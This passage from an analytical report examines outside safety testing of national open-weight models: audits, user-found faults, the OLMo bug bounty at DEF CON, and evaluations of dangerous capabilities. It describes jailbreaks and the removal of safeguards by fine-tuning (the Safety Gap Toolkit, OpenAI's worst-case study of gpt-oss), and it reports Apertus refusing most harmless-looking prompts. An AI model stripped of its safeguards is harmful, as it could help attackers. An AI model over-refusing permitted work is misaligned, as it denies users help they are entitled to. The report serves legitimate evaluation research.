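Broad academic safety comparisons could fill some of these gaps, but the two examined here include none of the national models. Akiri and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety of 14 models from large or well-known AI companies on English prompts with their safety on prompts in four languages.

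That comparison would be especially relevant to models built for national languages. Among the 12 models that did not already have a perfect score, the average fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the other languages were included. Individual results varied widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and Meta's Llama 3 8B from 0.61 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models improved slightly. These figures are not enough to predict how GPT-SW3 would behave in Swedish or Falcon in Arabic. The full set has 2,680 prompts, which is a small job for a rented machine. Akiri and colleagues have also published their prompts, so anyone could try them on Falcon. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the reason national models are left out. Researchers probably choose widely used models that reviewers will recognise.

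### Audits of the training-data summaries

The most consistent outside scrutiny of Apertus has been of its documentation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. It checks whether each section is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and combines the results into a transparency score and a usefulness score.

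AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) gave the summary for the first Apertus 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness, the highest scores among the summaries the lab assessed in its initial research. The lab published the assessment in January 2026, four months after the model's release, and revised it in March. Its criticisms were modest. For example, it asked for a more precise account of the types of text in the training data and a list of the EU languages covered.

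Version 1.5 did much worse, scoring 54.24% and 60.99% in AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). Almost the whole drop comes from one section of the new summary. There, the developers say they used crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, but give none of the details that the template then calls for. That section scored 2.35% for transparency and zero for usefulness. AIAL found the summary as good as its predecessor in most other respects.

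This is the clearest case in the inventory of outsiders catching a decline between two versions of a model. The builders of Apertus 1.5 publish their data lists and preparation code elsewhere, so a low grade for one form doesn't mean they have become secretive. AIAL evaluates a document rather than the model's behaviour, so a model with a perfect summary could still give dangerous advice.

### Faults that appear in use

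Some of the most useful findings about Apertus came from its users. They reported that the first version's output broke down in long conversations, particularly when the user switched languages. The developers' benchmarks had not measured this failure. Xu and colleagues responded by adding an automatic check for repetitive text to their test suite.

Liip (2026), a Swiss digital agency, put Apertus 1.5 into a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich, one day after the model's release. The chatbot searches the city's web pages and gives the model the relevant text. On 7 August 2026 the agency asked Apertus 1.5 20 questions that Apertus 1.0 had already answered. An automated scorer rated each answer from 1 to 6. The share of acceptable answers (above 2) fell from 100% with Apertus 1.0 to 85% with Apertus 1.5, while the share of good answers (above 3) rose from 65% to 75%.

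The test has only 20 questions, so each answer accounts for five percentage points. The agency's figures from real users changed in the same direction. Acceptable answers fell from 91.5% of the old version's 1,466 answers to 87.1% of the new version's 287, while good ones rose from 40.2% to 59.2%.

The score dropped because version 1.5 tends to decline to answer when the retrieved passages do not clearly contain an answer, whereas version 1.0 would attempt one. When asked for the mayor's name, version 1.0 gave an outdated name and scored 3, while version 1.5 responded that the information was missing and scored 2. The scoring rule rates the newer response as worse, though many people would prefer it to a wrong name.

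The Apertus team told Liip that the pattern matched its own measurements. Xu and colleagues report that, on a set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose over the later stages of training from 3.6% to 81.5% for the 8B model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the 70B model. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the final figures. A web agency and the developers noticed similar behaviour using quite different methods, which makes the finding stronger than either test alone.

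The Zurich test also shows how easily a tester can blame the wrong component. The chatbot scored 6 in German and 2 in English when asked how old the city is. Liip attributes the gap mainly to the search program, which had trouble matching an English question to German pages. Members of the Apertus team reviewed a draft of the post, which probably improved its accuracy, but an inventory should record the review.

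Companies that prepare models for customers find another kind of fault. The Swiss company OnPrem.ai tried out a pre-release copy of the 70B model and found that, after sending a request to a software tool, the model could keep writing and invent the tool's reply. OnPrem.ai traced the problem to a faulty configuration file, and the developers corrected it.

A few studies use the internal access that open weights allow. The Apertus project collects such work on a public platform, Apertus Claritas. In one study, a program that reads the 8B model's internal activity could detect repetition before it appeared in the text. In another, a method for spotting invented facts failed on Apertus at first because the model's internal signals grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers, but it worked well after corrections. Because the project runs the platform, anyone compiling an inventory has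 to check who carried out each study before counting it as independent.

### The record in November 2026

The table lists the outside tests found in a short search. The search covered one archive of research preprints, with one or two queries for each model, plus the audit pages, company posts and database entry discussed above. It did not systematically cover news reports, language leaderboards or vulnerability databases. A dash means only that this search found no tests, so some may still exist.

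| What outsiders examined | Falcon | Apertus | GPT-SW3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to harmful requests | drhyrum: 40B-Instruct, August 2023, English | LatticeFlow AI: version 1.0, release day | – |
| Toxicity and bias | *BTLM-3B-8K*: 7B, September 2023, English | – | – |
| Usefulness for hacking | – | Orange Cyberdefense: version 1.5, before release | – |
| Quality of answers in use | – | Liip: version 1.5, two weeks after release, in German, English and French | – |
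| Training-data summary | – | AIAL: version 1.0 after four months, version 1.5 after 12 days | – |
| Openness of the release | European Open Source AI Index: H1 34B | European Open Source AI Index: version 1.0 70B | European Open Source AI Index: 6.7B v2 |
| Rerun of the developer's safety tests | – | – | – |

The dashes for GPT-SW3 are the least reliable, because they rest on a single query. Outside results for Swedish and the other Nordic languages it covers are most likely on leaderboards for those languages, so a fuller search should start there. Outside safety tests seem less likely to exist, because the model is older and weaker than its rivals and researchers have little to gain from showing that it misbehaves.

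Apertus has the fullest record of outside testing. Its openness may be one reason, since AIAL could grade the summary only because the builders had published it. But the Zurich test and LatticeFlow's needed only a working copy of the model, which is also available for Falcon. Local interest probably matters at least as much. Swiss companies test what their customers will use, and they have customers who want a Swiss model.

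Outsiders have mostly found faults that show up quickly or that someone has a practical reason to look for. A user notices when a long conversation turns to nonsense, an agency notices when its chatbot stops answering, and an auditor with a checklist notices an empty section. One person can demonstrate a jailbreak in a few minutes. It takes much longer to measure how often a safeguard fails across thousands of requests, in the languages a model was built for, and to repeat this for each new version. The results also rarely make headlines. The developers of Apertus and Falcon have done part of this testing themselves, but the inventory contains no outside check of their results.

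## Whether more testers find more faults

The case for relying on outside testers depends on how many there are. Each person may examine only a small part of a model, but if enough people look, somebody should notice each serious fault. Open-source programmers have made this argument about software since the 1990s, and researchers have checked it against the security record.

### The argument from open-source software

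In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that more testers find more faults. He was explaining why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote and published as readable code, was so reliable. Linus Torvalds, who led the project, sometimes released more than one new version a day and let users find the faults. Raymond summarized the lesson as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's Law.

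He explains that more users strain a program in more ways, and each brings slightly different tools and habits. An extra tester may not make the hardest fault easier to find in general, but makes it more likely that somebody has the right tools to find it.

Raymond also mentions conditions that the slogan leaves out. His testers volunteered because they used the software and cared whether it worked. Many could fix faults as well as report them, and Torvalds kept them interested by publishing corrections quickly. Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under its own complexity and could run for months or years without stopping. That shows reliability in ordinary use, but a program can work well for years and still contain a flaw that lets an attacker in.

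### The security record of open software

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is the usual counterexample. A missing length check let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes at a time from an affected server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012. Anyone could read it, but the flaw did not become public until April 2014, after a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. A large share of the world's secure websites depended on OpenSSL, but its foundation received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and hardly anyone had the job of reading the code.

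Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. In February 2024 this person deliberately released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into affected machines. Part of the malicious code was only in the release files, so people who read the public source repository would not have seen all of it.

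Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later because remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Supporters of open software can fairly count this as a success, since Freund traced the delay to its cause before most stable Linux systems had adopted the new version. But he was working on something else when he noticed the delay.

In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams compared the change logs of a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with its known security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to contain a flaw than other files, according to the abstract in *Publications*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of Meneely's papers. A year later they added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers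 had changed were at least four times more likely to have a flaw.

These results are weaker evidence against Raymond's argument than they seem. The developers were changing the code, so each of them could introduce a flaw as well as find one. Meneely and Williams could also count only known flaws, so a file examined by many people may have had a higher count because more of its flaws had been found.

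A 2014 study of Google's Chromium browser is more relevant, because Meneely and seven colleagues looked at reviewers, who check other people's changes. They analysed 159,254 reviews and 667 security flaws found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to contain a flaw, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had reviewed security fixes before.

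Ordinary faults were also a poor guide to dangerous ones. In 2015 Felivel Camilo, Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium with 703 security flaws. The files with the most bugs for their size were not those with the most security flaws. In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), Meneely reports that only 3% to 6% of the files in the three projects he studied had a known security flaw after release. He writes that finding such flaws requires a developer to "think like an attacker", which takes expertise.

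All of this evidence is correlational and comes from a handful of projects. *Is open source security a myth* compares published flaws and patches in 17 open and closed software packages. It calls the debate "rife with beliefs and guesses" and notes that many earlier studies covered one or a few packages.

### What carries over to language models

The Chromium results probably carry over best to ordinary faults, which users run into while working, as they did when Apertus broke down in long conversations. A dangerous capability doesn't interrupt anyone's work. To find it, someone has to ask the right questions and know enough to judge the answers. So a long list of ordinary faults is weak evidence that outsiders would also have found a dangerous capability.

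The finding about too many developers does not apply to people who download and test Apertus, because they leave the original file unchanged. More testers therefore cannot make the published model worse.

Models are in some respects harder to check than software. A programmer can open OpenSSL's code and see that a check is missing, but nobody can read 70 billion parameters that way. Outsiders have to infer most faults from the model's behaviour.

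A single failure also proves less about a model than about ordinary software. A program that crashes every time a user enters a certain date has a bug, but a model may answer a question badly once and well the next nine times, and no one expects it to be right every time. To show that a safeguard is weak, a tester needs many attempts and a clear statement of how the model ought to behave.

### The arithmetic of many testers

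A simple formula shows when numbers help. Suppose a model has a particular fault, and each of n testers finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Each tester misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this with p = 0.1. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The last column is for a reader who first thought the fault was as likely to exist as not, and then heard no report of it. It assumes that testers report whatever they find.

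| Testers | Chance that somebody finds the fault | Chance that it exists if nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 40, all independent | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 40, all using the same three test sets | 27.1% | 42.2% |
| One specialist | 10.0% | 47.4% |
| None | 0% | 50.0% |

The 40 testers in the second row are equivalent to three independent ones, because testers who put the same questions to the same file will get nearly the same answers. Repeating the questions helps confirm a result, but it doesn't test anything new. Someone who counts published evaluations without checking which test sets they used will overestimate how thoroughly people have looked for faults.

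The chance p that a tester finds a fault also depends on the fault. If each tester has only a 1% chance of finding it, 40 independent testers have a 33% chance between them, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. A specialist with a 50% chance is as likely to find it as 69 of those testers together. If no tester asks about pathogens, p is zero for every fault in that area, and adding more testers of the same kind will not uncover those faults.

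An average value of p, the chance that one tester finds a given fault, can hide faults that none of the testers can find. Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the faults and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.1, but 40 independent testers would find only about half of the faults, compared with 98.5% if p were 0.1 for every fault.

The same arithmetic applies to a government office. A team with a 10% chance of finding a fault will probably miss it. Official tests can also have gaps. In a 2010 study in RIT's list, Ben Smith and six colleagues attacked two electronic health record systems and, among other things, exposed every user's login details. They concluded that the most widely used certification tests would not have detected the flaws they exploited. But a mandate can keep p above zero for risks that no outsider has chosen to study.

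### Where outsiders put their effort

To map how testing is distributed, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. For each, they recorded whether it covered bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label and moderate data. They scored the level of detail from 0 to 3.

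Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 for how fully they described their tests, and developers' reports averaged 0.77. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring method, since developers received a zero for every topic they ignored, while outside studies seem to have been scored only on topics they covered. A fully described test can also still be a bad one. Even so, outsiders often supplied detail that developers had left out.

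Outside testers did not spread their work evenly. The dataset has 2,719 outside entries, each recording one source's test of one version of a model on one topic. Just over half (1,388) concern sensitive content such as hate speech, 162 concern privacy, and none concern working conditions, which outsiders can hardly study unless developers disclose them. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that people know more about sensitive content and find it easier to measure than the other topics.

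The distribution across developers is even more uneven:

| Developer | Releases in the study | Outside entries |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 242 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 216 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 184 |
| BigScience | 3 | 76 |
| EuroLLM | 1 | 1 |
| G42 | 1 | 1 |

EuroLLM, a European consortium, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that Reuel and colleagues class as a government organisation, resemble the builders of national models more closely than Google does, and each has a single entry. BigScience, the academic project that published the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022, has more entries per release than Google, so a model does not need a large company behind it to attract testers. But researchers had few open models of BLOOM's size to study at the time, so a model probably does need to be unusual or to arrive when there are few alternatives.

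TII is the only builder of the three national models in the study. Its own reports averaged 0.64, with zeros for bias and privacy. Government developers as a group averaged 0.36, the lowest of the four types of organisation. The group is small, but the figures suggest that state-backed developers leave a lot for outsiders to test.

Reuel and colleagues found most outside testing on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and believe that popularity is the main reason. They call the neglect of less prominent models "a systematic blind spot", but concede that their selection method favoured visible models. They included only peer-reviewed outside studies, which would exclude a company post like LatticeFlow AI's test of Apertus. Their seven topics do not include weapons or cyberattack, so they did not measure how much outside testing covers those risks.

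### The OLMo exercise

In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, offered prizes for finding flaws in OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show that the model behaved in a way that contradicted its documentation. Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

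McGregor and colleagues do not state how many reports the reviewers accepted. The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, most commonly because a report gave a single example of a known weakness without evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day, the organisers introduced awards of $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. One participant won at least two of the larger awards and a $1,000 bonus. At those rates, the money could have paid for at most about 110 reports, and fewer if the larger awards were common.

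Most participants tried to get past the model's safeguards. So many submitted single jailbreaks that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. In the formula, 495 people using similar methods count as far fewer than 495 independent testers.

OLMo's documentation seemed to support its use for legal advice, so a participant with a background in policy research asked the model for some and showed that part of it was wrong or invented. The organisers changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The finding was important because lawyers had already submitted invented cases from other chatbots to courts. Discovering the fault required no skill in breaking safeguards.

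The hackers' reports were useful too. They revealed jailbreaks that OLMo's safety team had not accounted for, and while processing the reports, the reviewers discovered that the safety filter was more permissive than they had expected.

Few participants used OLMo's openness. Most worked through a chat interface, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the event's tools limited automated searches and attacks that use the weights. With more than two days and better tools, the same participants might have tested the model more thoroughly. The reviewers also needed specialists, for example to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. More testers would have created more of this specialist work.

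### Popularity, publication and English

Researchers prefer to test well-known models because a fault in a model that millions of people use matters to more readers, and because other researchers can build on the result. A paper showing that GPT-SW3 cannot help with a cyberattack would be useful to a Swedish official, but journal editors might reasonably find it dull. English also has the most test sets and automated scorers, so studies in English are cheaper to run and easier to compare with earlier work. One person whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that evaluation resources are poorer for some regions.

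Judging answers in another country is also harder. The reviewers at DEF CON found that content illegal or taboo in one culture may be acceptable in another, so a scorer designed around American norms may misjudge what Falcon writes for readers in the UAE.

Download figures roughly show how much interest a model attracts. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models. TII claimed more than 55 million for the whole Falcon family in May 2025. Hugging Face's public pages show only the past month's downloads for each version, so a lifetime total for GPT-SW3 would have to come from AI Sweden.

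Download counts are weak evidence of testing, because one automated system can download the same file many times and most people who download a model want to use it, not test it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running Apertus, a tiny number compared with four million downloads. By TII's count, Falcon has had many times more downloads than Apertus, but the inventory contains fewer outside tests of Falcon.

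Popularity can also divide testers among more models. Lavrovsky knew of more than 100 models that others had derived from Apertus. AI Singapore, for example, adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, partly because Apertus's builders disclose the training data. Each derivative needs its own tests, and if 40 testers each chose a different one, more than 60 would remain untested.

### Testers who know the language

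Supporters of national models can reply that worldwide popularity is the wrong measure. A Swiss model matters to Swiss companies, universities and newspapers even if American researchers ignore it, and these local testers know its languages. Their tests would also be independent in the way that counts in the formula, because a Romansh speaker who writes new questions tests behaviour that no English test set covers.

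The evidence for Apertus partly supports this reply. Some users were calling the first version "unusable" within weeks. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, has run internal tests and often prefers Apertus for translation involving Switzerland's four national languages. Liip, the agency behind the Zurich chatbot, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 gives more useful answers but still trails commercial models in faithfulness, meaning how well the sources support each part of an answer. Liip had not yet used Apertus in client projects. Its candor makes its praise more credible, while Artificialy has more reason to speak well of the model because it uses it in client work.

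These local testers were all checking whether Apertus was good enough to use, which is sensible for a company but does not lead anyone to write harmful requests in Romansh or Swiss German. The inventory contains no outside test that used such requests.

The reply is weaker for Falcon and GPT-SW3. Hundreds of millions of people speak Arabic, Falcon's home language, so there are plenty of potential testers. Yet both of Falcon's outside safety results in the inventory are in English, and the inventory has none for GPT-SW3 in any language.

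Local knowledge also helps much more with some risks than with others. A Swedish speaker can tell whether an answer is insulting, badly translated or wrong about Swedish law. But judging instructions for making a toxin takes a specialist, and specialists in weapons-related work are scarce.

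## Whether dangerous capabilities have been covered

The outside tests of Falcon and Apertus described so far mostly concern refusals, the quality of answers and paperwork. Government testers also want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Testing for that takes different methods, and the tester has to use them on a copy of the model that no longer refuses.

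### What each kind of test can show

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three methods that developers use for weapons and cyber risks: automated assessments, red-teaming by experts, and trials with human participants. Automated assessments include simple question sets and long tasks, which support different conclusions.

The cheapest test is a set of questions. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but they cover background knowledge that an attacker would also need. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. A score near 25% is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A high score shows that it knows the material, as many students do, but not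 that it could guide a beginner through a dangerous project.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work because the model has to troubleshoot virology experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, ran it on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

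Multi-step tasks test what a model can do as well as what it knows. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program in a sealed computer environment to find hidden text. A cyber range is an imitation network in which the model must combine several such steps. Wallace and colleagues consider failure in these exercises strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack alone. Success would not guarantee that it could attack a real company. Biology has no safe equivalent of a complete attack, so testers use harmless substitutes, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

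An uplift trial measures whether people do a task better with the model than without it. The organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless task and the same internet access, but let only one group use the model. This kind of trial comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, because a model may contain plenty of knowledge and still give a beginner poor explanations.

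Such trials need many volunteers. If 10% of people complete the task without the model and 20% with it, the organisers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 30 people in each group, they could reliably detect only a jump from 10% to about 40%. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

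Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Krueger's point matters most for models that capable. Testers can conclude more about a weak model, because one that fails easy questions about laboratory work is unlikely to answer hard ones correctly.

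### Testing without the safeguards

Refusals can make an open-weight model look much less capable than it is. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it declined to answer them. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology. That copy scored above 20%, their rough estimate for human experts.

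Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. Their software, which they published through the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates those capabilities from two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of harmful requests the model complies with

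As an illustration, suppose a model answers 60% of the WMDP questions correctly. The formula gives 3% if the model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and 57% if it complies with 95% after someone removes its safeguards. The safety gap is 54 percentage points, even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

For the second measurement, Dombrowski and colleagues had an AI model write harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and kept 1,111 of them. They published the requests without answers. A second AI model judges whether the model under test complies. A better test would use realistic requests and compare the replies with experts' answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no collection of such requests and answers, and warn that publishing one could be a security risk.

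The formula is a rough substitute because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Guessing also inflates the result, because a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would still score 25%.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the toolkit to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 500 million to 72 billion. The safety gap was wider in larger models. If Falcon and Apertus follow the same pattern, refusal tests are most misleading for their largest versions.

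Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which further training on apparently harmless material weakened a model's refusals. Some of the more than 100 models that others have derived from Apertus may therefore refuse less than the original.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, using OpenAI's own training methods.

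They made one copy that almost never refused requests. They trained another to use a web browser and work on biology problems, and a third to solve 264 hacking exercises. They published none of the modified copies.

One of their biology tests was new. Experts with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and nobody could find online, then wrote questions about what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. A model could not have memorised the answers from the internet, as it might with an older public test. The researchers kept 52 procedures and, for comparison, gave 12 other experts one question on each procedure.

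The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the test of unwritten laboratory know-how and lower on the other three in-house tests. It generally did better than the open-weight models, but often only slightly. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

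SecureBio's part of the study covered human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology. Across its four tests, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. No version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and none of the models, including o3, completed a cyber range exercise without hints. The modified model often wasted time, misused its tools or stopped too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level exercises. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

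OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to existing biological risk, and released it. The company was judging its own product, but it worked with SecureBio and described the study's weaknesses openly. One is that the researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models or give them all the same tools. They may therefore have underestimated what those models could already do, which probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it should. Other weaknesses could make it look safer than it is. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker could add back biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. The study gives a careful estimate of the worst case, but a determined attacker might exceed it.

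### The cost, and who can pay it

An outsider can run the Safety Gap Toolkit much more cheaply. Its safeguard-removal stage handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight H100 accelerators. Falcon 180B, Apertus 70B and GPT-SW3 40B are all smaller than that. At the earlier price of $3 per accelerator per hour, the machine costs $576 a day.

Repeating OpenAI's study would cost far more. At the same price, a million dollars buys about 333,000 accelerator hours, or almost five years on the eight-accelerator machine. The testers would also need biologists to write new questions and hacking experts to build the exercises. OpenAI also had its own training software to start from. Few universities could pay for this work without a large grant.

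Some of the necessary skill exists outside government. SecureBio has the biology tests, FAR.AI has published the toolkit, and security companies employ penetration testers. These organisations could divide the work on a national model, but someone would have to pay for it and bring the results together, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Tests of Apertus, Falcon and GPT-SW3

The developers of Apertus 1.0 tested by hand whether it could give useful instructions for making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons at home. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, they jailbroke the model first because they could not count on an open-weight model's refusals. It produced fragments that might seem credible to the public, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than other quickly accessible sources.

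The developers also gave the model instructions that experts recognise as dangerous and asked it to predict the outcome. In every language they tried, it gave only general safety warnings and did not identify that the instructions could produce a weapon. In a separate test, it gave no useful advice on military tactics. The developers judged these risks "sufficiently mitigated" and found no reason to delay the release.

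This was a reasonable first check, but outsiders can't tell how thorough it was. The appendix that describes it doesn't give the number of weapons questions, the testers' qualifications or a score. Its sample prompts are about health advice and private individuals.

The process for Apertus 1.5 was more formal. Xu and colleagues describe a manual review of every candidate version, which could block the release. They tested copies with and without safeguards in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Without safeguards, the model wrote realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none they examined would have been enough for someone working at home or added to what was already on the web. The model refused less often in Serbian, but this did not change their verdict.

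They kept the detailed criteria secret because these could help an attacker, but they offer the review report on request. That is a sensible compromise, and outsiders who want to check the verdict can start by asking for it.

The review also left out the manufacture of biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker working at home would lack the equipment or materials, and that these tests matter more for frontier models than for medium-sized ones. However, their summary table marks the whole category of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as evaluated. A reader who saw only the table would overestimate what the review covered.

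They used WMDP as a further check on dangerous knowledge:

| Model | WMDP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 54.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1 |

All of these models score well above 25%, so they have some of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Xu and colleagues did not try to lower Apertus's score, because the test overlaps with ordinary scientific knowledge. They attribute the small rise in its score between versions 1.0 and 1.5 to a general improvement in ability.

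Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company with early access, found that Apertus 1.5 was of limited use for hacking and much less capable at it than other common open-weight models. The model also did not follow fixed output formats reliably enough for automated attacks. This evidence is independent, but only the developers' summary of it is public.

The two federal bodies with early access to Apertus had different tasks. The developers sought outside expertise on weapons risks from Spiez Laboratory, a government laboratory in the Federal Office for Civil Protection, but they have published no findings from it. They credit the Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence department, with taking part in the tests of hacking ability.

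None of the published tests of Apertus included the specialised training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The tests show what the model could do without its refusals, but not what an attacker with time and money could train it to do.

Much less is public about the other two models. The short search for the inventory found no outside test of either model's weapons or hacking capabilities. TII's safety figures for Falcon H1R measure whether its answers are safe, so they don't show how much the model knows.

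### Why outsiders leave gaps

The most obvious obstacle is a lack of expertise. A security researcher can see whether an attack on a test machine worked, but few outsiders can judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work. Many mistakes that matter in a laboratory are never published, so OpenAI asked experts to write questions from their own experience.

The best test questions also have to stay secret, because publishing dangerous questions with correct answers helps attackers, and future models may learn the answers in training. But other groups then can't use the questions or check their quality. Government testers can share such material within classified systems, while outsiders have to negotiate access one organisation at a time.

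Legal uncertainty may also deter independent researchers. Rules on weapons information and hacking tools differ between countries, and a university may hesitate to let a student collect a model's detailed answers about pathogens even if no law clearly forbids it. A government laboratory normally has explicit permission for such work.

Even testers who overcome these difficulties may not publish their results. A reassuring result may again be too dull for a journal. If they published an alarming one, attackers would learn which model to download, so it might be more responsible to tell the authorities and publish nothing.

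A lack of public reports is therefore less reassuring for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary faults. The earlier calculation of how much it should reassure a reader depends on testers reporting what they find, and they have good reasons not to publish findings about dangerous capabilities. The public record could be empty because nobody looked, because somebody looked and found nothing, or because somebody reported a finding privately.

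### The capability bound

Supporters of publishing national models can reasonably reply that a model doesn't need to be tested in full if it is weaker than one already tested. This inference, called a capability bound, is that if a stronger model adds little risk even without its safeguards, a weaker one should add little too.

One version of the argument requires no safety test. If anyone can already download a model at least as capable as Apertus for weapons work, publishing Apertus gives an attacker little that is new. This holds even if both models are dangerous, because the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Xu and colleagues reason similarly when they describe Apertus's limited capabilities, rather than its refusals, as its main defence against malicious use.

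To apply either version, one has to show that the national model really is weaker. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives a first indication. A common rule is to allow six operations per parameter for each training token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Apertus 1.0 70B |
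|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.74 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 56% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 14% |
| GPT-SW3 40B | 40 billion | 320 billion | 8 × 10^22 | 1% |

The figure for Apertus 1.0 70B is the developers' estimate, and the rule gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10^24. All four models are below the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A 405-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest Llama 3, would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on as many tokens as Apertus 1.0.

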